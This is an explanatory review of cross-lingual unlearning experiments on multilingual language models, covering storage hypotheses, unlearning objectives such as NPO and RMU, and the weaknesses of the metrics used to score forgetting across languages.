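# Cross-lingual unlearning experiments and where multilingual models store knowledge

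## The question and how unlearning experiments test it

Cross-lingual unlearning experiments test whether a language model that has lost a fact in one language has also lost it in others. Researchers train a multilingual model on text in one language until it stops giving a certain answer, then ask the same question in another language. This matters in practice because someone who wants a company to delete their personal data from a model wants it removed in every language. The results are also evidence about whether a multilingual model stores each fact once for all languages or separately for each.

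In *Multilingual Amnesia*, Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) taught a multilingual model, Aya-Expanse 8B, a set of invented biographies in ten languages. In one example, they trained the model, using only English examples, to forget Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, an invented writer who won the Prix Goncourt. When they then asked in English what awards he had received, the model made up a "Pearl of the Persia award", but when they asked in French, it answered that he had won the Prix Goncourt.

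The model may have held the fact twice and lost only the English copy in training, but the example cannot show this. The teaching included French biographies, so a French copy could exist. The model could equally have a single record of the prize that French questions still retrieve but English questions no longer do. The Goncourt is also perhaps the most famous literary prize in France, so a model that had never read about Al-Kuwaiti might well name it when asked in French about a writer's honours. Telling these possibilities apart requires knowing which languages the model learned the fact in, how the removal worked, and what a model without the fact would have answered.

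### How facts get into a model, and how people try to get them out

A language model uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, its weights, to turn a stretch of text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Pretraining sets most of these weights. The model processes an enormous corpus, largely from the web, and after each batch of text the training procedure shifts the weights slightly to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. This reduces the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. The model learns facts in the process. After enough sentences about Canberra, it gives "Canberra" a high probability after "the capital of Australia is", though nobody chose where in the weights to store that fact. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of chosen examples.

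A multilingual model is pretrained on text in many languages, usually with one set of weights for all of them. Its developers don't usually assign separate parts of the network to, say, French and Hindi, so any such division comes from training. The amount of training text also varies greatly by language. A low-resource language, one with little text in the corpus, may have no document on a given fact.

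Developers who want a model without certain knowledge can filter documents on that subject out of the corpus before pretraining, or they can act after pretraining. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) applied a strict filter on a small scale. It continued pretraining an English model on a Persian corpus after removing every mention of the subjects of the tested facts, so whatever the model could then answer about those subjects in Persian had to come from English. Filtering works only on subjects chosen in advance, so excluding another subject later requires pretraining again.

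Unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never trained on chosen data. *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) proposed it as an alternative to cleaning the data, which requires retraining. The examples to remove form the forget set, and the examples whose knowledge must survive form the retain set. Zhang, Lin and colleagues point out in *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) that the best method in principle is to retrain from scratch on the retain set alone, but that this is often intractable. Practical methods therefore try to approximate the result by further fine-tuning.

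A developer who filters English documents on a subject out of the training data but leaves the Hindi ones needs to know whether the model can learn facts from Hindi text and then state them in English. Unlearning experiments test this indirectly and take far less compute than pretraining a model twice.

### Three accounts of storage

Under the shared-storage hypothesis, a multilingual model keeps one internal record of a fact and uses it in every language. French and English text about Canberra strengthen the same record, and the model uses that record to answer questions in either language. Under the separate-copies hypothesis, the model forms a separate record from the text in each language, so it can store a fact in English but not in French, or store it twice.

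Correct answers in many languages don't show whether a model stores a fact once or separately for each language, since both would produce the same answers. Ifergan, Choshen and colleagues (2024), in *Beneath the Surface of Consistency*, tested this with knowledge editing, a family of techniques that overwrite a single fact in a trained model. They concluded that high consistency across languages does not necessarily imply a shared representation, particularly for languages with different scripts. *Skill Issue* (2026), summarizing earlier work, makes the stronger claim that even knowledge that seems consistent is "often shown to be stored twice rather than shared".

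Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of Facts in Multilingual Language Models*, looked at storage more directly, mainly in multilingual BERT, a 12-layer model pretrained on Wikipedia in 103 languages. They gave it sentences with a blank and kept the facts it completed correctly. For each fact, they recorded which neurons (single units of the network) departed furthest from their average, then compared these patterns between languages. For the sentence "William Pitt the Younger used to work in" followed by a blank, English and German produced similar patterns, and so did Indonesian and Malay, but the two pairs differed from each other. So a model could hold one copy of a fact for each cluster of languages, rather than a single copy or one per language. Multilingual BERT is small and old, though, and how much it shares between languages may be a poor guide to current systems.

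Papers on this topic use "language-independent" in two opposite senses. Zhao and colleagues apply it to separate copies, because each language's record exists independently of the others. Other papers apply it to a record that belongs to no language in particular.

*How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (2024) is the clearest source for a third, mixed account, in which languages share some parts of recall but not others. It breaks recall into steps. To complete "The capital of France is", a model forms representations of the subject (France) and the relation (capital of), then extracts the answer. The researchers found that an internal vector formed while the model processed one language could be used with an input in another. They inferred that the subject and relation representations are largely common to all languages, whereas the extraction of the answer is specific to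 each.

That picture fits a common description of how multilingual networks process text. A network is a stack of layers, each of which passes its results, called hidden states, to the next. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2026) summarises work that finds three phases: early layers take in the text of a given language, middle layers work in a concept space shared by all languages, and late layers specialise in producing the output language.

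According to *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), if a fact in different languages corresponds to overlapping sets of parameters, forgetting it in one language may carry over to others. If the overlap is incomplete, removal can succeed in the source language but leave traces elsewhere.

### The rival explanation: the removal did not remove

That rule assumes that unlearning erases a fact. Unlearning may instead suppress the fact, which blocks the answer but leaves the model's internal record in place. In that case, a surviving French answer reflects where the block applies and is not yet evidence of where the model stores the fact.

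The worry that unlearning may hide knowledge without removing it predates the multilingual experiments. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) asked how one could know that information is gone from a model that simply abstains whenever a certain person comes up, and whether an algorithm might change the outputs only around one particular wording of a question. In *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem within a single language. After they used Hindi questions in Latin letters to unlearn facts, the same questions in the native script still brought out the answers. Explaining this by separate copies of the facts would require one copy per alphabet, so a block that depends on the form of the question seems likelier.

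Suppression is compatible with all three accounts of storage. A model might store a fact once and suppress it only for English questions, or store ten copies and suppress each one. To tell suppression from erasure, researchers have to look inside the model or try to recover the fact. One way to look inside is to use a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the answer from the model's hidden states, regardless of what the model outputs.

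### Teach, remove, ask

These studies share a design that grew out of English-only unlearning research and adds languages as an extra set of variables.

1. Researchers take a multilingual model and fine-tune it on question-answer pairs in language A, the teaching language, until it answers them well.
2. From the same starting point they fine-tune a second model on the same material minus the forget set. This is the retain-only model, and it shows what true absence of the knowledge looks like.
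3. They return to the taught model and fine-tune it again, now with an objective that pushes it away from the forget set. The forget examples are in language B, the removal language.
4. They ask for the fact in language C, the query language, and score an answer in language D, the answer language.
5. They compare three models on the same question: the taught one, the unlearned one and the retain-only one.

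Residual access is the share of the original gap between the taught model and the retain-only model that remains after step 3. Zero means that the unlearned model performs the same on the fact as a model never trained on it, and one means that the removal had no effect.

Studies differ in which language roles they vary. Farashah and colleagues taught the facts in all ten of their languages together and varied the removal and query languages. Xiang and colleagues varied the teaching, removal and query languages separately over English, Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish, which makes 125 combinations when each role has one language. They chose these five to separate language family from script. German shares both with English, Turkish shares only the script, Russian only the family, and Chinese neither. Skow and colleagues covered 174 language-script pairs and scored the query language and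 the answer language separately.

That last step matters for the storage question because a model may understand a question in French but struggle to answer it in French, particularly if it writes French poorly. If the question and answer are always in the same language, a low score could mean either that the fact is missing or that the model cannot express it in that language. Asking in French and scoring an English answer partly separates these two possibilities.

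The retain-only model is a baseline for guessing. Many questions about a person have guessable answers. For example, a name like Al-Kuwaiti suggests a birthplace, and a novelist has probably won some prize. Without this baseline, researchers would count lucky guesses as surviving knowledge. The original, untaught model would be a poorer baseline because, unlike the taught model, it has not learned the style of the questions or the facts in the retain set. Skow and colleagues therefore trained a matching retain-only model for each of their 103 taught models.

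A model that produces gibberish in every language has also stopped stating the fact, so researchers also check the retain set, in both the query languages and the removal language. They also have to decide how long to run the removal. Skow and colleagues stop every method at the same degree of forgetting in the removal language, so a method cannot look good in the other languages merely because it did more damage.

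### Invented authors

Nearly all of this work uses one dataset, TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning), which contains 20 question-answer pairs for each of 200 fictitious authors, 4,000 in all. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 write the biographies. Their first attempt used a generic prompt and produced too little variety. Most of the authors were born in the 1970s, very often in 1975, and wrote books with "echoes", "shadows" or "tides" in the title. To get a more varied set, the team chose each author's birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' occupations in advance and took words for the titles from a list of real books. The forget set contains 2, 10 or 20 authors (1, 5 or 10 per cent), and the others form the retain set. Two further sets of questions, on real authors and on general world facts, test whether unlearning has damaged knowledge less closely related to the forget set.

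Researchers use invented people because this lets them control the model's only source of information about those people. Nobody knows how often a real fact appeared in pretraining, in which languages or in what words. Researchers can train a model on text about an invented author in English and never in French, which is impossible to arrange for a fact about Canberra. Using invented people also makes it practical to train the retain-only model, because researchers only have to repeat a short fine-tuning run and not the whole pretraining.

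Fine-tuning taught Llama-2-7B the material, raising its word overlap with the correct answers from 0.36 to 0.98. The model scored 0.36 before it had read anything about these authors, presumably because the answers repeat much of the questions. This is one more reason to compare scores with a baseline instead of with zero.

This control makes the experiment less realistic. A model may store a fact learned in a few passes over 20 tidy question-answer pairs differently in its weights from one that appeared thousands of times, in many contexts, during pretraining. The setup is more realistic for the narrower case Maini and colleagues had in mind, a private individual who appears in a single Wikipedia article.

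TOFU is also in English, and its multilingual versions are machine translations. Farashah and colleagues used Google's service, and Xiang and colleagues used Gemini. Translation keeps the facts parallel across languages, as intended, but it can introduce oddities. In the French question about the Prix Goncourt, for example, the writer's surname has become "Al-Koweïtien", so his name differs between the English and French versions.

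### What each account predicts

Suppose researchers use English text to remove a fact from a model, then ask for the fact in French. The result they should expect depends on how the model stores the fact and which languages it learned the fact from.

| Account | The model learned the fact only from English | The model learned the fact from every language |
|---|---|---|
| Shared storage | French questions work before removal. Erasing the record through English ends them too. | The same, since there is still only one record. |
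| Separate copies | French questions fail from the start, apart from guesses. There is nothing to lose. | The French copy, and the French answer, survive. |
| Mixed | French questions work, though less well. They survive if removal touched only the English-specific part and fail if it reached the core. | French weakens without vanishing, and by different amounts in different languages. |

These predictions assume that unlearning erases the knowledge it reaches. If it only suppresses that knowledge, the French answer can survive in either column, even if the model stores a single record shared across languages.

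If a model learned a fact only from English, as in the left-hand column, the fact's survival in French is evidence that English unlearning did not fully remove it. The French answer cannot come from French training text. The fine-tuning contained no French sentence about the author, and neither did pretraining, since he does not exist. The answer must therefore come from what the English text put into the weights. Either the method suppressed the answer without removing the fact, or it removed only an English-specific part. The right-hand column does not support this inference, because English unlearning could have missed a separate copy learned from French text.

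If the model learned a fact in every language, a French answer that survives English unlearning is consistent with almost any explanation. Losing the French answer is more informative. English unlearning should have spared a separate French copy, so the loss suggests shared storage, provided that the model still answers other French questions properly. However, a block triggered by the author's name, whatever the surrounding language, would produce the same result.

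The English-only inference has three qualifications. First, the model must have answered the French questions correctly before removal, or there is nothing to survive, and models often have weak access to knowledge through languages other than the one it was taught in. Second, the retain-only model must do clearly worse than the unlearned one, or the surviving answer may be a guess. Third, the inference rules out French text as the source of the record, but it does not rule out a second record. English fine-tuning could in principle change some weights used mainly for English questions and others used mainly for French questions, leaving two records from the same training.

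Facts from pretraining don't fit cleanly into either category, because a real fact may have appeared in the training data in three languages or in ninety, and researchers seldom know which. Zhao and colleagues tried to reconstruct this by checking whether a fact appeared in a given language's Wikipedia. If it did not, they treated a correct answer in that language as possible transfer from another. The reasoning is the same as in the English-only case, but with much less control over the data.

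### The removal methods

The removal step fine-tunes the model to forget examples in one language, and the objective has no term for any other language. Any effect on French after English removal comes from changing weights that both languages use, so the spread of forgetting is evidence of what the languages share. Unlearning objectives differ in how strongly they change the model and which parts they change.

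In the formulas, $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ assigns to answer $y$ given question $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability under a frozen copy of the model from before unlearning. $F$ is the forget set, $R$ is the retain set, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the indicated set. Training always minimizes the objective.

Gradient ascent is ordinary training in reverse. It raises the loss on the forget set instead of lowering it, which amounts to minimising

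$$L_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{F}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

Gradient ascent is meant to reverse the steps by which the model learned. It lowers the logarithm of the probability of the right answer, which has no lower bound. Reducing that probability from 0.001 to 0.000001 changes nothing that a user would notice, yet it improves the objective as much as reducing it from 1 to 0.001. Zhang and colleagues show with a simple classifier that the updates stay at roughly constant strength on examples that the model has already unlearned. In their experiments, the model's general ability quickly dropped to zero and its output turned into gibberish, a failure that they call catastrophic collapse.

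Gradient difference adds a counterweight. While the loss rises on the forget set, ordinary training continues on the retain set:

$$L_{\text{GD}} = -\alpha_1\,\text{CE}(F) + \alpha_2\,\text{CE}(R).$$

CE is the cross-entropy, the usual training loss, and the two weights set the balance between the terms. Farashah and colleagues set both weights to 1. In the multilingual setting, the language of the retain examples matters. Xiang and colleagues' objective uses retain examples in the removal language, so it doesn't directly protect the model's abilities in other languages.

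Negative preference optimization, or NPO, puts a brake on gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues proposed

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{F}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right].$$

Differentiating the formula gives the gradient-ascent update multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$, where $r$ is the ratio of the answer's current probability to its original probability. At the start, $r$ and the multiplier are both 1. With $\beta = 1$, the value that Farashah and colleagues use, the multiplier falls to about 0.18 by the time the answer is a tenth as probable as before, and it keeps shrinking towards zero as the probability falls further. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the multiplier approaches 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues prove that the drift towards collapse is exponentially slower under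 NPO than under gradient ascent.

NPO is a cut-down version of direct preference optimization (DPO), a method for training a model to favour one answer over another. Xiang and colleagues use the full version as their main removal method. For each forget question they pair the true answer, $y^-$, with a refusal along the lines of "I don't know", $y^+$, and minimise

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{F}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

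The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the objective falls as the refusal becomes more probable relative to the true answer. Maini and colleagues found DPO unstable on TOFU and used a simpler variant, which trains the model in the ordinary way on the retain set and on forget questions whose answers are replaced with one of a hundred ways of admitting ignorance. Both methods teach the model to give a sensible-sounding reply instead of nonsense, which suits a deployed product. They are awkward for testing where knowledge is stored, because a model can learn to answer "I don't know" without losing the fact.

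Representation misdirection for unlearning, RMU, leaves the answers alone and works on the hidden states, a contrast with NPO that *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) draws explicitly. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced it alongside a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge. Researchers pick a layer and a random direction $\mathbf{u}$, which stays fixed throughout, and train the model so that forget text produces hidden states $h_\theta$ close to a scaled-up copy of that direction, while retain text goes on producing the states $h_{\text{ref}}$ that it did before:

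$$L_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{F}\,\lVert h_\theta - c\,\mathbf{u}\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{R}\,\lVert h_\theta - h_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2.$$

The squared distances are averages over the tokens of each text, and $c$ sets the size of the false states. Later layers cannot process these states. In the seven-billion-parameter model Zephyr-7B, RMU cut accuracy on the biology questions from 63.7 to 31.2 per cent, where guessing gives 25, while accuracy on a broad test of general knowledge fell by only one point. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, trace the effect to lower confidence in individual tokens, which leads to wrong or nonsensical replies.

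It is unclear whether RMU erases knowledge or only suppresses it. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning methods, describes RMU and similar methods as suppressing the meaning of the forget data in the hidden states. *The WMDP Benchmark* provides some evidence of erasure, since linear probes did only slightly better than chance at recovering the answers from an unlearned model. However, a simple probe can miss a fact that the model still stores.

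The choice of layer could matter a great deal in cross-lingual experiments. If RMU scrambles a layer in the shared concept space, it should affect French questions as much as English ones. If it scrambles an earlier layer, where the network is still processing English as English, French text might be unaffected. Dang and colleagues found that standard RMU is less effective in the middle and later layers, so it may work best in the early layers, where languages have least in common under the three-phase picture.

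## How forgetting is scored across languages

After the removal step, researchers score the model's answers, and different scoring methods can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model. In one experiment, Qwen2's recall of the forgotten facts was zero in four of five languages by a word-overlap score, but an AI judge found between 36 and 64 per cent of those facts intact in the same answers.

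### Answer probability and word overlap

To compute a length-normalized answer probability, the evaluator doesn't need the model to write anything. The evaluator feeds the model the question and then the correct answer, one token at a time, and records the probability that the model gave each token in advance. The product of these is the probability of the whole answer, which shrinks with every extra token. Researchers therefore take a root that matches the answer's length:

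$$p = P(a\mid q)^{1/|a|},$$

where $|a|$ is the number of tokens in answer $a$. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, their product is 0.045 and the score is the cube root, about 0.36.

Normalizing an answer's probability by its token count doesn't make scores comparable between languages. Models often split words in low-resource languages into many more tokens than English words. After the first few tokens of a long word, the rest are often nearly certain, which raises the score whether or not the model knew the fact. A probability of 0.2 in Hindi and 0.2 in English may therefore reflect different amounts of knowledge, so each language needs its own retain-only baseline.

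Word overlap compares a model's answer with a reference answer. The usual version, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed, and divides its length by the length of the reference. Some versions also penalize long answers. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a wrong answer that scores high. The reference answer for Al-Kuwaiti, the invented prizewinner, says his father is a florist and his mother a game developer. One unlearned model wrote the same sentence but made them an architect and a journalist. By a simple word count, the wrong answer shares 11 of the reference's 14 words, an overlap of 0.79. The AI judge used in the paper's English tests did little better, scoring the answer 0.74 out of 1.

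### Truth ratio and forget quality

TOFU avoids generated text by testing whether the model prefers the right answer to wrong ones. For each question it supplies a paraphrase of the correct answer, $\tilde a$, and $N$ wrong answers in a similar form, $\hat a_1,\dots,\hat a_N$. The truth ratio is

$$T = \frac{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} P(\hat a_j\mid q)^{1/|\hat a_j|}}{P(\tilde a\mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}.$$

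If a model assigns the wrong answers an average probability of 0.05 and the right answer 0.5, the ratio of wrong to right is 0.1, and the model clearly retains the fact. A model without that knowledge should assign the answers about equal probabilities, which gives a ratio near 1.

Forget quality, TOFU's main score, compares the unlearned model's truth ratios on the forget set with those of a retain-only model, which was trained without the forgotten authors. It is the p-value of a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the two distributions. A value near 1 means the test detects no difference between the two models, while a value near 0 is strong evidence that they differ.

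Forget quality is a p-value, so it depends on the number of questions as well as the size of the difference. Gupta and colleagues tested a method that leaves the model's weights unchanged and adds trained vectors to the prompt. Its forget quality fell from 0.266 with 40 forget questions to 0.006 with 200 and about 0.001 with 400, which the researchers treated as a collapse. Its average truth ratio on the forget set hardly moved, at 0.717, 0.708 and 0.723. Some of the apparent collapse may come from the larger number of questions, since a test with 400 can detect a difference that a test with 40 misses. For the same reason, a high forget quality on TOFU's smallest forget set, which has 40 questions about two authors, is weak evidence of forgetting.

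Papers also use the name "forget quality" for different comparisons. TOFU compares the unlearned model with one trained only on the data to be retained, while *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, by Lizzo and Heck, describes a comparison with the original model, presumably the one before unlearning. If they computed it that way, a high value would mean that unlearning had changed little, which is the opposite of what it means in TOFU. The description may just be loosely worded, but it makes their forget-quality figures hard to compare with those in other papers.

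### Residual access and equal forgetting

Skow and colleagues build the retain-only baseline directly into their score. They average the length-normalized probability of the correct answer over the questions for a given pair of query and answer languages, then compute residual access as

$$R = \frac{p_U - p_O}{p_{FT} - p_O}.$$

Here $p_{FT}$ is the average for the taught (fine-tuned) model, $p_O$ for the retain-only model and $p_U$ for the unlearned model.

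Suppose the taught model gives the English answers a probability of 0.85, the retain-only model 0.02 and the unlearned model 0.06. Then $R = 0.04/0.83$, or about 0.05, so unlearning has removed about 95 per cent of the probability that teaching added. If the taught model gives the French answers a probability of only 0.11, and the other two figures stay the same, then $R = 0.04/0.09$, or about 0.44. The leftover probability is the same in both languages, but the French score is about nine times as high because teaching had raised the probability much less in French.

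Both figures are correct, but they serve different purposes. For someone worried about a leak, a probability of 0.06 is equally small in either language, and an $R$ of 0.44 doesn't mean that the model will state the fact 44 per cent of the time. For studying where knowledge is stored, $R$ is more useful because it measures the share of French access that remains after unlearning in English. But $R$ is unstable when there was little access to begin with. A change of 0.01 in the unlearned model's probability moves $R$ by 0.11 in the French example and by 0.012 in the English one. Skow and colleagues therefore look for the languages that most resist removal only among those where the taught model's probability is at least 0.10 and exceeds the retain-only model's by at least 0.05. The French example would meet both conditions.

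Residual access can also fall below zero, when the unlearned model gives the right answer less probability than a model never trained on it. A negative value doesn't mean better forgetting, because a model without the knowledge would still be right sometimes by chance. Negative values can hide failures when results are averaged. When question and answer were both in another language, gradient difference removed 110.5 per cent of the added access on average, but in the worst language an average of 26.2 per cent remained.

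To stop every method at the same degree of forgetting in the removal language, Skow and colleagues save the model at frequent intervals during unlearning and compute its progress in each removal language, which is essentially $1-R$. They then pick the first saved model whose average progress is at least 0.95, with no removal language below 0.90. This rules out gains that come from extra damage, and it prevents a method that stopped early from appearing to preserve the retained facts well only because it has forgotten less. In *μ²-Bench*, a benchmark covering 12 languages, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) instead tune every method until the model's probability on the retained facts reaches 90 per cent of the taught model's, then compare how much each has forgotten. Their rule suits a developer with a limit on acceptable damage, but Skow and colleagues' rule is better for studying where knowledge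 is stored, because the amount of forgetting in French means little unless the amount in English is known.

Equal progress on one wording of a question doesn't guarantee that the fact has been removed equally. In Skow and colleagues' Hindi example, the answer's probability fell from 0.538 to below 0.001 in Latin letters, which the removal questions used, but only from 0.984 to 0.955 in the native script.

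### Answers in the wrong language

The Qwen2 result comes from *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning* (2025), by Hwang, Kim and colleagues. They tested Qwen2-7B, which has strong multilingual abilities, and Llama 2, which was trained mostly on English. They invented 40 people and wrote seven questions about each, covering gender, birthday, job, country of residence, religion, education and hobby. They taught the models these facts in English, German, Chinese, Russian and Korean until the models recalled them almost perfectly, then had them unlearn some of the facts using only English examples.

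After unlearning, Qwen2 answered nearly every question in Chinese, whatever the language of the question. The researchers measured this with N-Mix, the percentage of overlapping three- to six-word runs in an answer that a language detector classifies as not being in the question's language. They also asked ChatGPT whether each answer contained the same information as the reference, regardless of language.

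| Language of the question | N-Mix | Word overlap on forgotten facts | Share of forgotten facts the judge found correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| English | 100 | 0.00 | 0.43 |
| German | 100 | 0.00 | 0.43 |
| Korean | 96 | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| Russian | 100 | 0.00 | 0.36 |

By word overlap alone, unlearning in English appeared to erase the facts in German, Korean and Russian too. In a model that had learned the facts in all five languages, that would be evidence for shared storage. But the judge found that the model still gave many of the answers, but in Chinese, which removes most of that evidence. Word overlap also fell to between 0.00 and 0.03 on the retained facts in every language except Chinese, although the judge found 92 per cent of them intact on average.

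On Llama 2, which hardly ever switched language, word overlap instead understated forgetting. The overlap score on the forgotten English facts was 0.87, but the judge marked only 43 per cent of the answers correct. The answers followed fixed templates, so a wrong answer could still match most of the reference.

Hwang and colleagues suggest that gradient ascent lowers the probability of the English words in the forgotten answer, and that a model with close links between languages can achieve this by giving the answer in another language. Several results fit this explanation. Llama 3.1, another multilingual model, switched to Spanish for English questions, with an N-Mix of 99. Each multilingual model switched to the language whose internal representations were most similar to those of English, though for Llama 3.1 the similarity was only slightly higher for Spanish (0.94) than for German (0.93).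 When all the teaching languages were included in the removal, the average N-Mix fell below 1 in both models. But the explanation doesn't fully account for why Qwen2 also answered German and Korean questions in Chinese, since English unlearning put no direct pressure on German or Korean words.

The forget set also seems to contain only 14 questions per language, covering about two people, because every score for the forgotten facts in the judge's column is a multiple of one fourteenth. If so, German and Russian differ by a single question. Some of what the judge counted as surviving knowledge could also be lucky guesses. The researchers drew gender from two options, religion and education from three each, and country from ten, so a model that knew only these lists would get about a fifth of the answers right.

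Answer probability has a similar weakness. If the model is likely to reply in Chinese, it gives a low probability to the first word of a German answer even if it knows the fact, and residual access then records some forgetting that didn't happen. Checking only probabilities or only overlap would miss this.

### Judging meaning instead of words

One alternative is to use a multilingual entailment model, which takes two texts, possibly in different languages, and estimates whether the first implies the second. If a French answer implies the English reference, the evaluator counts the fact as recalled. An answer more specific than the reference can pass, since "born in Kuwait City" implies "born in Kuwait", but a vaguer answer can fail even though it is true.

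Other researchers ask a general-purpose language model whether the answer and the reference mean the same thing. They can give it both texts in the original language or translate them into English first. Translation helps when the model is weak in the answer's language, but a badly translated correct answer will look like forgetting.

Skow and colleagues use a judge that breaks each reference answer into separate facts and marks each as fully, partly or not disclosed in the reply. It flags gibberish and wrong-language replies separately, but still counts any disclosure in them. Across the methods they compared with this judge, between 6.5 and 12.9 per cent of replies were in a language other than the one requested, so the problem extends beyond gradient ascent on Qwen2. A human rater who checked 192 facts agreed with the judge on 81.8 per cent of them. The judge was reliable on full disclosure,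 but its combined rate for full and partial disclosure was 11.4 percentage points below the human's. It therefore tends to miss partial leaks, which makes unlearning look more successful than it was.

### Following one fact through several languages

Separate scores for each language can hide which facts survive. If a model correctly answers half the questions in English and half in French, it may have lost the same facts in both languages, or it may still hold every fact in one language or the other. *Knowledge Beyond Language* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proposes two measures that track each fact across languages. The researchers taught Llama 3.1 8B invented profiles in eight languages, then removed some of the profiles using the same languages. They also tested the model in Afrikaans and Spanish, which they had not used to teach or remove the profiles.

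The Knowledge Separability Score starts by giving each fact a forgetting score, which is 1 minus either the share of languages in which the model still answers correctly or the average answer probability. The first version is the probability that a randomly chosen fact targeted for removal has a higher forgetting score than a randomly chosen retained one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. A second version, based on precision and recall, penalizes methods that also damage retained facts. Its chance level is the share of the data targeted for removal, which is 0.01 when researchers target 1 per cent.

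With 1 per cent of the facts to remove, NPO's scores based on answer probabilities were 0.99 on the first version and 0.88 on the second in the eight teaching languages. Pruning, which removes parts of the network instead of retraining it, scored 0.91 on the first but 0.12 on the second, because it also raised the forgetting scores of many retained facts. In Afrikaans and Spanish, NPO reached only 0.70 and 0.03 on the two versions. Hwang and colleagues conclude that unlearning is harder in languages outside the teaching set, but the measure alone can't establish that. If the model never learned the profiles well in Afrikaans, its retained facts would also look forgotten, and the score would be low whatever the unlearning did.

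The Knowledge Persistence Score covers pairs of languages. For languages $l_1$ and $l_2$ it is

$$ps(l_1,l_2) = \frac{\text{forget-set facts the model gets wrong in } l_1 \text{ but right in } l_2}{\text{forget-set facts the model gets wrong in } l_1},$$

averaged over all the choices of $l_2$. Zero means that whenever the model has lost a fact in the first language, it has lost it in the others too. With NPO and the eight teaching languages, the average was 0.15 when the researchers removed 1 per cent of the facts, 0.37 at 3 per cent and 0.31 at 5 per cent. So at 3 per cent, a fact that failed in one language still had better than a one-in-three chance of succeeding in another.

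The score depended heavily on the starting language. At 3 per cent it was 0.44 starting from Hebrew or Tamil but 0.17 from English, which scored lowest at every size. Forgetting may have been more thorough when the model lost a fact in English, but the formula counts every wrong answer as forgotten, and a model with weak Hebrew will get many Hebrew questions wrong that it could always have answered in English. Lucky guesses in the second language also push the score above zero. Subtracting the score of a retain-only model, and checking which facts the taught model could answer in each language before removal, would deal with both problems.

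The same group's *μ²-Bench* takes the first of these steps for the separability score, dividing the difference between the unlearned and retain-only models by the retain-only model's score. This baseline is flawed because the taught model learned the profiles only in the teaching languages, while the retain-only model learned the retained ones in the hold-out languages as well. Some of the gap between the two models in the hold-out languages therefore comes from this extra teaching, not from unlearning. The benchmark also shows that unlearning in several languages at once can produce answers that mix languages, so unlearning in more languages doesn't always fix the problem the group found in 2025.

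### A low leak rate in translation

Gupta and colleagues seem to provide the best evidence that unlearning in English carries over to other languages. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on the TOFU authors, unlearned two of them with each of four methods, including NPO and RMU, and asked the 40 forget questions in seven other languages. Dropping one poor translation left 1,116 checks. Only 33 answers, or 2.95 per cent, had a word overlap above 0.3, which the researchers counted as a leak. The leak rate was 10 per cent in German, 5 per cent in Spanish, 2.5 to 5 per cent in French and 2.5 per cent in Chinese. In Arabic, Hindi and Japanese it was zero for every method.

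These zeros could reflect missing knowledge, but scoring by word overlap could produce them even if the model answered correctly. If the reference answers were in English, a correct Arabic sentence would share almost no words with its reference, while a German sentence would share at least the author's name. The reference for Al-Kuwaiti's gender is six words long, and three of them are his name, so a German answer that wrongly called him a woman ("Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti ist eine Frau") would score 0.5 and count as a leak. If the references were in the same language as the questions, the software could have caused the zeros. By default, a widely used ROUGE package from Google discards every character except unaccented Latin letters and digits, so an answer wholly in Arabic script scores zero even against an identical reference.

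The pattern of leaks also seems to reflect the measure more than the knowledge. For each language, German, Spanish and Chinese, all four methods produced exactly the same leak rate, although they work in different ways. This is what one would expect if the same few questions crossed the threshold because of names or other shared words, but it would be a coincidence if the score tracked what each method left behind. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't check the threshold of 0.3 against human judgements.

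The taught model may also have been able to reveal little in other languages before unlearning. The reported rates cover only the unlearned models, so they don't show how often the taught model would have crossed the threshold. Skow and colleagues' results for the same base model suggest that it seldom would have, since teaching raised its answer probability by 0.76 in the teaching language but by only 0.03 on average when both question and answer were in another language. A fair test would give the taught, unlearned and retain-only models the same translated questions and have a judge score the answers by meaning.

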